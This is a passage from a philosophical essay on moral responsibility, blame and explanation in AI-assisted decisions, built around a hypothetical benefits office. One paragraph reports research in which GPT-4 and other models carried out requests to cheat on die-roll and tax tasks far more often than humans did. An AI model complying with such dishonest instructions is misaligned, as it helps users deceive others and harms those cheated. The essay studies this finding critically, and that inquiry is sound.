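The dial let people ask for cheating without saying so. Köbis and colleagues argue that this weakens the moral deterrents to cheating, including the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. This is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, because honesty also fell, to the researchers' surprise, among people who had to spell out each false report. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the study does not establish whether people felt less responsible.

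In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI system to carry out. In the die-roll task, there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. In a task about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 83% of income on average, compared with 85% for humans.

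The larger difference was in how often humans and AI models carried out the dishonest requests. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that humans complied with 42% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task, while GPT-4 complied with 93% and 61%. Many humans refused even though they could earn a bonus by complying. The other models the researchers tested also mostly complied, but all of the models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating in the user's instructions reduced it more than general reminders about honesty did.

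The benefits office has a setting like the dial. A manager under pressure to save money might be ashamed to tell her caseworkers to deny benefits to people who are entitled to them. She might find it easier to set the model to "reduce payments" and not ask how it does so. A caseworker who understood what the manager wanted might refuse, which is a reason to give caseworkers the power to refuse even if they are poor at catching the system's mistakes.

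### Whom observers blame

Most experiments on blame use vignettes, short invented stories in which the researchers change one or more details. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) used a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility. Her car's AI assistant could warn her of an approaching car, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but in some versions it was switched off. On a 200-point scale, readers rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the assistant was on than when it was off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, they gave both about equal credit. Oddly, readers held the assistant partly responsible even though they mostly described it as a tool.

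Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story with a warning device that did not use AI. Readers did not hold the device more responsible when it was switched on. They did rate the driver's responsibility 17 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' model. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people assign responsibility to AI than it is that only AI reduces the driver's share.

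Liu and Li (2026) studied a case closer to the caseworker's in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*. They asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 to judge a human reviewer after a legal decision gave too little weight to mitigating information. When the AI had only searched and organised documents, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. This fell to 4.44 when the AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and to 3.87 when the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76 across the same three versions. The versions differed in the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and his chances to intervene all at once, so the results don't show which of these mattered. Liu and Li also could not reconstruct why 18 other records were left out of the analysis.

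Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Some read about a human pilot and others about an AI pilot. Americans and Germans on average rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, and the Japanese average was close to the midpoint, although Sparrow had expected people to resist holding a machine morally responsible. In all three countries, participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but held the commander more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The average for pilot and commander together did not differ significantly between the two cases.

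Some of the blame seems to shift from the driver and the legal reviewer to the AI, while the commander seems to be blamed more. The loan officers in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies were also blamed more, by 9 to 14 points, when other people judged them. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared.

| Study | The person worked with AI, compared with | Responsibility given to the person |
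|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues | The same assistant switched off | Lower |
| Liu and Li | AI that only organised documents | Lower |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human teammate | Higher |
| Kneer and Christen | A human pilot under the same commander | Higher |

In these studies, people held an AI system more responsible than an inactive or minor aid, but less responsible than a human doing the same job. If the same is true at the benefits office, people will blame the caseworker less when the system helps with work he used to do alone, and more when it replaces a colleague who used to prepare the files.

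This explanation does not account for all the evidence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes two earlier studies of human and automated drivers that had conflicting results. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, but Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested.

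People may also blame an AI more when they think of it as having a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told participants about an AI system that showed violent videos to a small child. Some read that the system was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. They assigned it 10.2% of the responsibility, compared with 5.8% for the system without this description, while the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. But the shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. In another of Joo's experiments, where participants rated each party separately, giving the AI a personality again increased its blame but did not reduce anyone else's.

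Vignettes give readers facts that people often lack after a real accident, such as what the reviewer saw and what he was allowed to change. Readers have no money at stake and do not have to confront the person they blame. Their ratings cannot show whether they would complain to the office, sue the developer or accept an apology that blamed the software.

Joo describes a real case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in its first allocation of COVID-19 vaccines. Its leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Some of the doctors who protested chanted "Algorithm sucks", but they may also have blamed the leaders.

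### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator is usually the person nearest to the accident, even if others had more control over what happened.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Two days before the accident, a worker had left other valves closed after a test, and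 nothing in the control room showed this either. The plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running.

News reports nevertheless concentrated on human error. One Associated Press article mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects that blaming them drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators who had made those mistakes more likely.

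*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, describes a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's recommendations. If she misses a recommendation for a dangerous medicine, people blame her. The paper also quotes Elish's explanation of why the pilots took the blame for the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people. Nothing the autopilot did counted as a malfunction under its certification process, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. Similarly, if the benefits model applies a bad rule exactly as it learned it, an inspector looking for a malfunction may find no fault except the caseworker's click.

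The participants in Liu and Li's experiment seem fairer than this, since they held the reviewer less responsible when he could do less. But the researchers had told them how little he could do, while many newspaper readers in 1979 learned of the badly designed control rooms late or not at all. People may be reasonably fair to a reviewer when they know his working conditions, but the office, which knows those conditions best, has an obvious reason not to disclose them.

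### Three caseworkers

The principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers often trace to Kant, helps to decide what a reviewer deserves. People have a duty to do only what they can, so nobody deserves blame for failing to do the impossible. Ignorance also excuses people, but only if they are not at fault for it. Kneer and Christen mention a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem. If she had skipped the checks, her ignorance of the loose wheel would be culpable.

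Three caseworkers at the benefits office each approve a wrongful refusal. Ruth handles the claim of the woman who changed banks because she had left her husband. Ruth has plenty of time and reads the whole file, but nothing in it contradicts the low score, and her screen doesn't show the rule behind it. She could not have known that the refusal was wrong, so she is not to blame for it. But if she had already seen several puzzling refusals of people who had just changed banks, she would have a reason to report the pattern, even if she could not prove that any one refusal was wrong.

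If the developer and the office neglected to look for such rules, they are to blame instead of Ruth. If they took proper care, perhaps nobody is to blame, a possibility Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would accept.

Daniel has to clear 210 files in a seven-hour day, which gives him two minutes for each. Reading a file properly takes ten minutes, so he could read at most 42. He approves the refusal, which was based on out-of-date wages, without seeing the letter from the claimant's former employer. He does not deserve blame for failing to read every file, because he could not have done so in the time he had.

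But the principle that "ought" implies "can" excuses Daniel only from what he could not do. He could tell his manager that two minutes is too short, and spend his limited time on the claimants with the most to lose. If she would discipline him for slowing down, keeping up the pace is one of Aristotle's mixed actions, and blaming him much for it would be harsh. If he has already complained twice and she has ignored him, there is little left to blame him for.

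Suppose instead that Daniel has enough time, but his only way to object is the "return" button that puts the same letter back in the queue. He cannot stop the refusal this way, so he is not to blame for failing to stop it. His lack of power excuses him only if it explains what he did, so it would not excuse the caseworker in the Frankfurt example, who approves the refusal out of contempt.

The manager is to blame for setting the quota if she could have set a lower one. She may reply that she has no money for more staff. If that is true, the same principle excuses her for not hiring them, and whoever set her budget may be to blame instead. But it does not excuse her for telling claimants that a caseworker has reviewed their files, since she could stop saying this or ask her superiors to suspend automatic refusals until the office can check them.

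Colin has a quiet afternoon and only 20 files. A colleague has warned him that the earnings records are often out of date, and the employer's letter is one click away. He leaves it unopened because a correction would mean filling in a long form. When he approves the refusal, he does not know that the claimant has lost her job, but his ignorance is no excuse, because he knew he was risking her income to save himself some work. Even Zimmerman and Rosen, who think ignorance rarely deserves blame, could blame him if he had realised at the time that he ought to look.

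Colin may be less blameworthy than someone who reads the letter and refuses the claim anyway, since he might have corrected the mistake if he had seen it. Leniency is harder to justify if he avoided the letter so that he could refuse the claim without knowing it was wrong. If the office had lost the letter, opening the file would not have helped the claimant. Colin would then not be to blame for her losing the money, but he would have done his job just as badly.

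The manager can be culpably ignorant in the same way. If she sets the model to reduce payments and avoids finding out whom it refuses, she has chosen to stay ignorant. Her setting could cost many claimants their rent, whereas the people who set the dial to "maximize profit" gained only a few cents. Blaming her does not mean blaming Colin less, even though responsibility had to add up to 100% in some of Joo's experiments.

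## Why should the people affected be told the reasons?

Ruth was not to blame for refusing the woman who changed banks. Ruth's screen did not show the rule behind the score, so she did not know what she was approving, and knowing that is the epistemic condition for responsibility. The woman had no explanation either, but she needed one for different reasons: to object, to change something before applying again, or at least to understand why the office had refused her.

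The same explanation may not suit both Ruth and the woman. With training, Ruth could read a chart of the forty features that most affect a score, which might help her spot an odd score. The woman would do better with a single sentence about her bank account.

### What the reviewer needs

*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that someone can often be responsible for an AI-supported decision only if a human is in the loop, and that this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. The paper favours explanations that give reasons, which are most useful when the reviewer and the system disagree. If Ruth thinks a claim is sound and the screen shows only a score of 31, she can defer to the score or override it, but she cannot work out whether she or the score is wrong. If the screen shows that the system flagged possible undeclared earnings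 because the claimant changed banks, she can consider whether that is a good reason.

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina says that people who use an AI system to make a decision are obliged to evaluate its output as a reason for acting. In her example, someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal they cannot see, knowing only how likely an AI system thinks it is to be a dog. Babushkina thinks a responsible person would first ask what they need to know about the system before relying on it, rather than who will be to blame if the animal turns out to be a wolf. Someone who never asked this cannot give a satisfactory account of the decision afterwards, because they did not weigh the reasons when they made it.

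An explanation also makes it easier to blame the reviewer. Once the screen shows the rule, Ruth can no longer say she couldn't have known about it. This is fair if she has time to read it and the power to act on it. But Daniel has only two minutes for each file, so giving him the same screen would mostly make him easier to blame.

Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who operates the system. Whether the person affected by the decision can understand and question it is a separate matter.

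### Owing someone an answer

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts from Aristotle's two conditions but, like Watson, treats responsibility as owed to another person, the "patient", who may demand reasons. On this relational view, caseworkers need to understand the system partly because they may have to answer to the people it affects.

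The view covers a case that the control and epistemic conditions miss. Suppose a claimant's income was over the limit, and the caseworker checked this carefully before approving a letter that said only "Your claim has been unsuccessful." He had control and knew what he was doing, so he is fully responsible for a correct decision. But he has not given the claimant the reasons he owes her.

It is harder to say how much the caseworker has to explain. Doctors often cannot say how a diagnostic method works, and the philosopher Alex London argues that they can still meet their duties to patients. The caseworker might similarly tell the claimant that the model is right 95% of the time. That gives the office a reason to use the model, but not a reason to refuse her claim. A patient mostly wants a correct diagnosis, but a claimant is asking for an entitlement defined by law, so she can reasonably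 expect the office to say which of the legal conditions she failed to meet.

### Being able to argue back

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that claimants have a right to an explanation. She understands rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject. The right to explanation protects the interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes. This interest is especially important in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot avoid, such as a benefits office.

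People need a causal explanation of what generally leads to the outcome they want so that they can plan. They also need to know the rule and the reasons for applying it if they want to influence the rule or challenge a decision. Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. This led to a discrimination complaint, but only because his father, a retired lawyer, knew what to do with the information.

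Vredenburgh limits the burden of explanation by letting decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and by giving people free expert help. She cites an Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the next six would seem to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when they were rightly claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could dispute their debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

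A general description would not help the claimant whose wage record was out of date. "We compare your wages with the income limit" is a good rule, and the mistake is in the data. She needs to know that the office thinks she earned wages in April. Vredenburgh allows for more specific explanations when the stakes are high, and notes that US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for each refusal of credit. The case for doing this with public benefits seems at least as strong, and printing a wage figure in a letter costs very little.

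The woman who changed banks needs to know the general rule, but nobody knows it. The right Vredenburgh defends would count against using the model at all, because she would not let an institution distribute serious harms or entitlements through procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to comply.

Even if the office discovered the rule, it would be terrible advice for the woman, who would learn that she could have kept her benefits by staying in a joint account with the husband she had left. She should not have to adapt to such a rule, but she can object to it once she knows about it.

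An explanation can also matter to someone who has nothing to dispute. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* (2021) argues that giving people access to information is part of respecting their autonomy. A claimant who was refused for being over the income limit cannot overturn the decision, but knowing the reason can help her decide what to do next.

### Deciding with due consideration

A judge who settles a bail application by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she tells him exactly how she decided. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) use this case in *What we owe to decision-subjects* to argue that disclosure cannot fully explain what is wrong with opaque systems. They think decision-makers owe people "due consideration", which means using procedures that respond properly to people's moral claims on how the decision is made. They distinguish several duties:

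- Evidential consideration concerns how decision-makers establish the facts. They should not ignore readily available evidence in a person's favour, or use evidence that they ought to set aside, such as an applicant's race.
- Practical consideration concerns what they do with the facts. An employer who has promised a job to someone must give that promise proper weight.
- Agential consideration requires a moral agent to reason about what the person is owed and take responsibility for the decision.

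An opaque system can lead to breaches of the evidential duty that nobody notices. Grant and colleagues imagine a defendant with a long criminal record whose neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. A risk-assessment tool that was not designed to use such testimony will still rate him as dangerous, and a judge who simply follows that rating ignores evidence in his favour. Likewise, if the model uses only the earnings feed and Colin leaves the letter from the claimant's former employer unopened, the office has failed to consider her evidence, however clearly it explains the score.

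The office ought perhaps to disregard the change of bank. Removing a sensitive feature from the data does not always prevent a system from using it, because the system can infer it from other features. Amazon abandoned a recruitment system that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". If people often open a new account when a marriage ends, the benefits model may in effect be penalising separation. The office cannot disregard the change of bank if it does not know that the model is using it.

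To show that agential consideration is a separate duty, Grant and colleagues imagine a court that replaces each juror with a computer model. Each model uses the same rules and reaches the same verdict as the juror would have. They think this would still wrong the defendant, because no fellow citizen would have taken responsibility for the conviction. They accept that a judge can consult an opaque system and still give a case proper thought. But a person who defers blindly to the system adds nothing, so Daniel's hurried click does not give the claimant agential consideration.

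These duties explain why the office needs access to the reasons, but they do not show that it must share them. It could consider every claim carefully and still send letters that give no reasons. The claimants would then have received due consideration, but they would have no way to tell whether they had. We still need an argument like Coeckelbergh's or Vredenburgh's to get from a duty to have good reasons to a duty to disclose them.

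### Would an accurate black box be better?

A claimant might reasonably prefer a model that nobody understands if it makes fewer mistakes, but explanations can help people get mistakes reversed on appeal. Suppose that an opaque model wrongly refuses 30 of every 1,000 claimants and a transparent one wrongly refuses 50. If explanations help more than 20 of those 50 to reverse their refusals, and people refused by the opaque model win no appeals because they don't know what to dispute, the transparent model leaves fewer people wrongly unpaid. Appeals take time, though, and the people who most need the money may be the least able to pursue them.

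Grant and colleagues reply that the difference in accuracy is often small, and that opaque models may do worse in use than in testing because they pick up accidental patterns. One CV-screening tool, for example, learned to favour applicants called Jared. But they accept that accuracy is part of due consideration, and cite an AI system that outperformed radiologists at predicting breast cancer from mammograms. A patient has good reason to want the most accurate reading even if nobody can explain it. The objection is much weaker for the wage record, because the law already states the income limit and finding out when a job ended doesn't require a prediction.

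Others doubt that explanation is the right thing to demand. *No right to an explanation* denies that people generally have a right to an explanation of even a specific bureaucratic decision. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead. An audit of outcomes would probably have exposed the rule about changed bank accounts sooner than any single claimant could. But the other claimant would not have learned from it that her record showed wages in April, so the office needs to explain its decisions as well as audit their outcomes.

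### Explanations that mislead or lead nowhere

Engineers sometimes explain a complex model by building a simpler one that gives nearly the same results. If the two agree in 95% of cases, a claimant in the other 5% could receive a believable but false explanation of why her claim was refused. She might then spend weeks disproving something that had no effect on the decision. Vredenburgh acknowledges that such pseudo-explanations can give people an illusion of understanding and leave institutions more room to treat them unfairly.

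The office can test some explanations. If it says that April's wages caused the refusal, it can correct the figure and run the claim again. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Caseworkers can give false reasons too, since people often misunderstand their own motives. Grant and colleagues accept that their argument also counts against some human judgement. They would often prefer a simple model whose rules people can inspect.

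A benefits office can give a true explanation of a refusal, or even publish its entire model online, and still employ nobody who will discuss the refusal with the claimant. When Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility decisions, people received notices that gave the reason as "failure to cooperate", and they had no one to call. Vredenburgh quotes a state senator, Vi Simpson, who recalled that people used to be able to phone their caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing.

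Vredenburgh accepts that a claimant cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal unless there is a way to appeal. She also wants free advocates for people who cannot manage an appeal alone. Without that help, an office that sends out detailed reasons and waits for complaints leaves claimants to do much of its checking. Coeckelbergh's view suggests that someone at the office should also be able to listen to the claimant's reply.

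### Do explanations improve decisions?

The experimental evidence mostly concerns people in the reviewer's position. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole. The profiles came from real criminal records, which the researchers altered so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

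| | Alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people's decisions fairer, but the gaps they measured are no larger than chance would produce. The bottom row of the table, which is a simple calculation and not one of their results, shows the average gap for someone who has no racial bias and is right 60% of the time. With only four candidates of each race, one lucky guess changes a person's accuracy for that race by 25 points, so large gaps appear by chance. These gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. The researchers say a simulation they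 ran beforehand found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the experiment is still weak evidence that the charts reduced bias.

The researchers also report that participants became better at choosing whom to refuse. The share of refused candidates who had gone on to reoffend rose from 45% to 53% to 63%. Half of all candidates had reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so the 45% is suspiciously low. The small number of decisions may have distorted this measure too. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it (57% and 59%), and they found the version with the chart harder to use.

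Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Daish and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found explanations had no significant effect on people's trust in AI advice and could make their decisions less accurate. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people were more willing to accept advice when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate. These studies measured accuracy and trust, not fairness, so they don't directly contradict the parole experiment. But they suggest that an explanation on Colin's screen might just make him more comfortable leaving the employer's letter unopened.

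None of these experiments gave the explanation to the person the decision affected. She has a stronger motive than any reviewer to look for a mistake, and she often knows things the reviewer does not, such as the date her job ended. An explanation that barely helps Colin could therefore still be very useful to her.

### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to some explanation of certain decisions. Tech Policy Press describes the relevant parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act as protecting both fair outcomes and fair procedures.

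The EU Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

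This right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green thinks an agency can avoid this kind of limit by having a person rubber-stamp the output, but the caseworker's click may not be enough here. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, but the decision need not be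 solely automated.

For the claimant with the out-of-date record, the main elements should surely include the April wages. The woman who changed banks might get less from Article 86. The office could truthfully tell her that the system had found a high risk of undeclared earnings without mentioning her bank account. If the GDPR right applies to her case, she could also ask the office what different data would have changed the result.

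Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as the benefits model, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its formal date may not have changed. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and claimants may not be able to rely on it with confidence before December 2027.

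## Can an institution answer for what no single person decided?

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the claimant would put her question to the office, not to a particular employee. The office can reply only through its staff, and perhaps none of them made the decision she is asking about. The developer chose the records, the manager chose the cutoff score, and the caseworker approved the result. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for what a government does, because so many officials contribute to it.

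The philosopher Philip Pettit later described a more extreme case, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss this as the problem of "no hands", and think that both Thompson and Pettit reached their conclusions too quickly. In a case of many hands, a patient inquiry could find several people who each owe the refused claimant something, whereas in a case of no hands she could only turn to the office itself.

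In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap people attribute to AI is either the problem of many hands or a question about collective agency. In an earlier abstract, Llorca Albareda (2024) wrote that which of the two it is depends on what kind of agent the AI system is. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as we would a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, the problem is one of many hands.

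Most philosophers deny that existing AI systems can bear responsibility, so on this view the benefits office faces the old problem of dividing responsibility among many people. That seems right for the letter based on out-of-date wages, where several people were at fault. It is less convincing for the woman who changed banks. If the developer, the office and the caseworker all took proper care, they have no fault to divide. Llorca Albareda does say that AI creates new things for people to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training. Somebody chose the criteria that let the model count a change of bank against her, so an inquiry should start with that choice.

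### Everyone's responsibility or the organisation's own

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) says the debate focuses too much on who is liable for a particular harm. She draws on two philosophers who thought people could share responsibility before anyone had assigned them a task. Karl-Otto Apel held that all participants in public discussion are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure somebody has the job of solving them. Iris Marion Young, writing about sweatshops, argued that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, in proportion to their position and power.

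Young included victims among those who share responsibility, since they may have little power but know the system well and have the strongest motive to change it. Buddeberg applies this to the people who label training data for AI systems, often on short contracts and very low pay. At the benefits office, the woman who changed banks would share responsibility for getting the rule changed, perhaps by joining other claimants who have noticed the same pattern. Young meant that victims should take part in deciding what happens next, not that they are to blame.

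Shared responsibility of this kind gives the caseworkers, the councillors and the public a reason to look for bad rules that are nobody's job to find. But the woman still does not know whom to approach. If everyone is responsible for raising a problem, each person can wait for someone else to do it. Buddeberg recognises this, and says that shared responsibility is a basis for assigning particular responsibilities and does not replace them.

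The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some organisations are agents that can be responsible over and above their members. His main example, taken from Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level. But the law required a liable individual, and nobody was held responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

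List does not think this proves his view. Some harms may unfortunately have no one to answer for them, as when pedestrians happen to form a stampede although nobody did anything wrong. He therefore sets three conditions that any responsible agent must meet, whether a person or a group. Two are close to the control and epistemic conditions, and the third is moral agency, the ability to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them.

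The pedestrians meet none of these conditions as a group. A company can meet all three if it has procedures for raising moral objections, gathering information and changing course. The benefits office would meet them if complaints reached a committee that could change the rules. If complaints go to an inbox that nobody reads, the office may not be able to act on moral judgements.

This means an office could escape responsibility by being badly organised. List's answer to this problem is that the state should not let a powerful organisation operate until it has shown that it meets the conditions. On this view, if the ferry company did not meet them, it should not have been allowed to run a ferry.

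Critics object that a group can only do what its members do, so its responsibility must belong to them. List replies that an organisation's actions depend on its members but are not the members' own actions, much as a person's actions depend on muscles that are not responsible for them. Members can still be responsible for their own part, such as carrying out a decision, authorising it or designing the organisation that made it, but their individual responsibility need not add up to the organisation's.

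Sanctions are harder to transfer. List suggests fines and limits on what an organisation may do. A fine may make a ferry company more careful, but a benefits office would pay it out of public money, and claimants could end up paying for it. Ordering the office to switch off the model would be a better punishment.

List has also proposed that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it functions as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to that proposal, argues that the first option asks too much of the technology and that the second works only if there is already a good reason to hold the group that signs the agreement responsible. This is a fair point, because a supplier's signature may guarantee the claimant compensation without showing that the supplier did anything it should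 answer for.

### Three caseworkers and two tests

Suppose three caseworkers, Amira, Boris and Chloe, decide a claim together. The claimant is entitled to the benefit only if she meets both an income test and a residence test.

| | Income test met? | Residence test met? | Pay the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

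The office pays her if they vote on each test and then apply the rule, but refuses her by two votes to one if they vote on the claim itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. No caseworker has been careless or inconsistent, and their opinions are the same under both procedures. An office that combined the outputs of three AI models by majority vote could produce the same pattern.

Suppose they vote on the claim as a whole and refuse it. The claimant asks which test she failed. Boris would say residence and Chloe would say income, but the office can't give either answer as its own, because most of its caseworkers think she met the residence test and most think she met the income test. Boris and Chloe can each give her an honest reason, but she has no reason from the office to dispute. Voting on each test avoids this problem, but then Boris and Chloe have to help make a payment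 they both think is wrong.

When a decision depends on three questions, a group that settles each one by majority vote can reach a result that every member opposes. Suppose the office fines a claimant only if she had earnings, left them off her form and knew that she had to report them. Each of the three caseworkers doubts a different one of these facts and accepts the other two. A majority therefore accepts each fact, and the office fines her, although none of the caseworkers would have done so. List describes a court of three judges that could find a defendant liable in the same way.

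Pettit concludes that no individual can be held responsible for such a result, since they all opposed it. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any of the three caseworkers could have prevented the fine by voting against a claim they believed, such as that the claimant had earnings. Braham and van Hees consider this a reasonable alternative, so they hold the caseworkers responsible for not taking it. Duijf and Van De Putte have since examined whether gaps in responsibility can arise even when members may vote untruthfully.

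Strategic voting may be acceptable on a political committee, but a caseworker who did it would be entering a finding she thought false on an official record. Pettit is therefore more persuasive about the benefits office. But the caseworkers have a better option. They can point out, before the fine is issued, that none of them supports it. If the procedure gives them no chance to do this, whoever designed it bears some responsibility.

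### No gaps, no fragments, no dictator

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, proved a more general result about decisions that involve several people. They count a person as responsible for some feature of an outcome if the person is minimally autonomous, helped to cause that feature, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. They then consider three properties that a procedure might have:

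1. It has no dictator, meaning nobody who can force any outcome whatever the others do.
2. It has no gaps, so at least one person is responsible for every feature of every outcome.
3. It has no fragmentation, so everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features.

They show that any procedure that leaves no gaps in responsibility and never fragments it lets one person dictate the result.

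Their example of fragmentation is a hiring committee with three candidates: a man and a woman who both work on social choice theory, and a man who works on econometrics. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of the male theorist. The member who voted for the woman is responsible for the department hiring a theorist, since she could have voted for the econometrician, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for the econometrician is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a theorist. Only the chair is responsible for everything about the appointment.

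Braham and van Hees reject dictators and think that gaps are worse than fragmentation, because a gap leaves nobody with a reason to prevent the same harm from happening again. They accept that fragmentation makes it hard to compare people's shares of responsibility when each is responsible for something different, and that people who had an equal say can end up with unequal responsibility.

The claimant at the benefits office should therefore expect several partial answers. The developer can answer for the earnings feed, the manager for the two minutes per file, and the caseworker for not opening the letter. A partial answer is not necessarily evasive, but the claimant should not have to collect the answers herself, so the office needs someone whose job is to put them together.

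The theorem shows only that any procedure without a dictator can sometimes produce a gap or a fragment. It treats every combination of possible outcomes, including trivial ones, as a feature that might matter morally. It also leaves out responsible groups, so someone who accepts List's view could hold the office itself responsible where its staff leave a gap.

### Responsible for there being no one responsible

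Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, look for a responsible individual even where there is a responsibility gap. They start from a demanding definition, under which a person is responsible for a harm only if they could have prevented it no matter what others did later.

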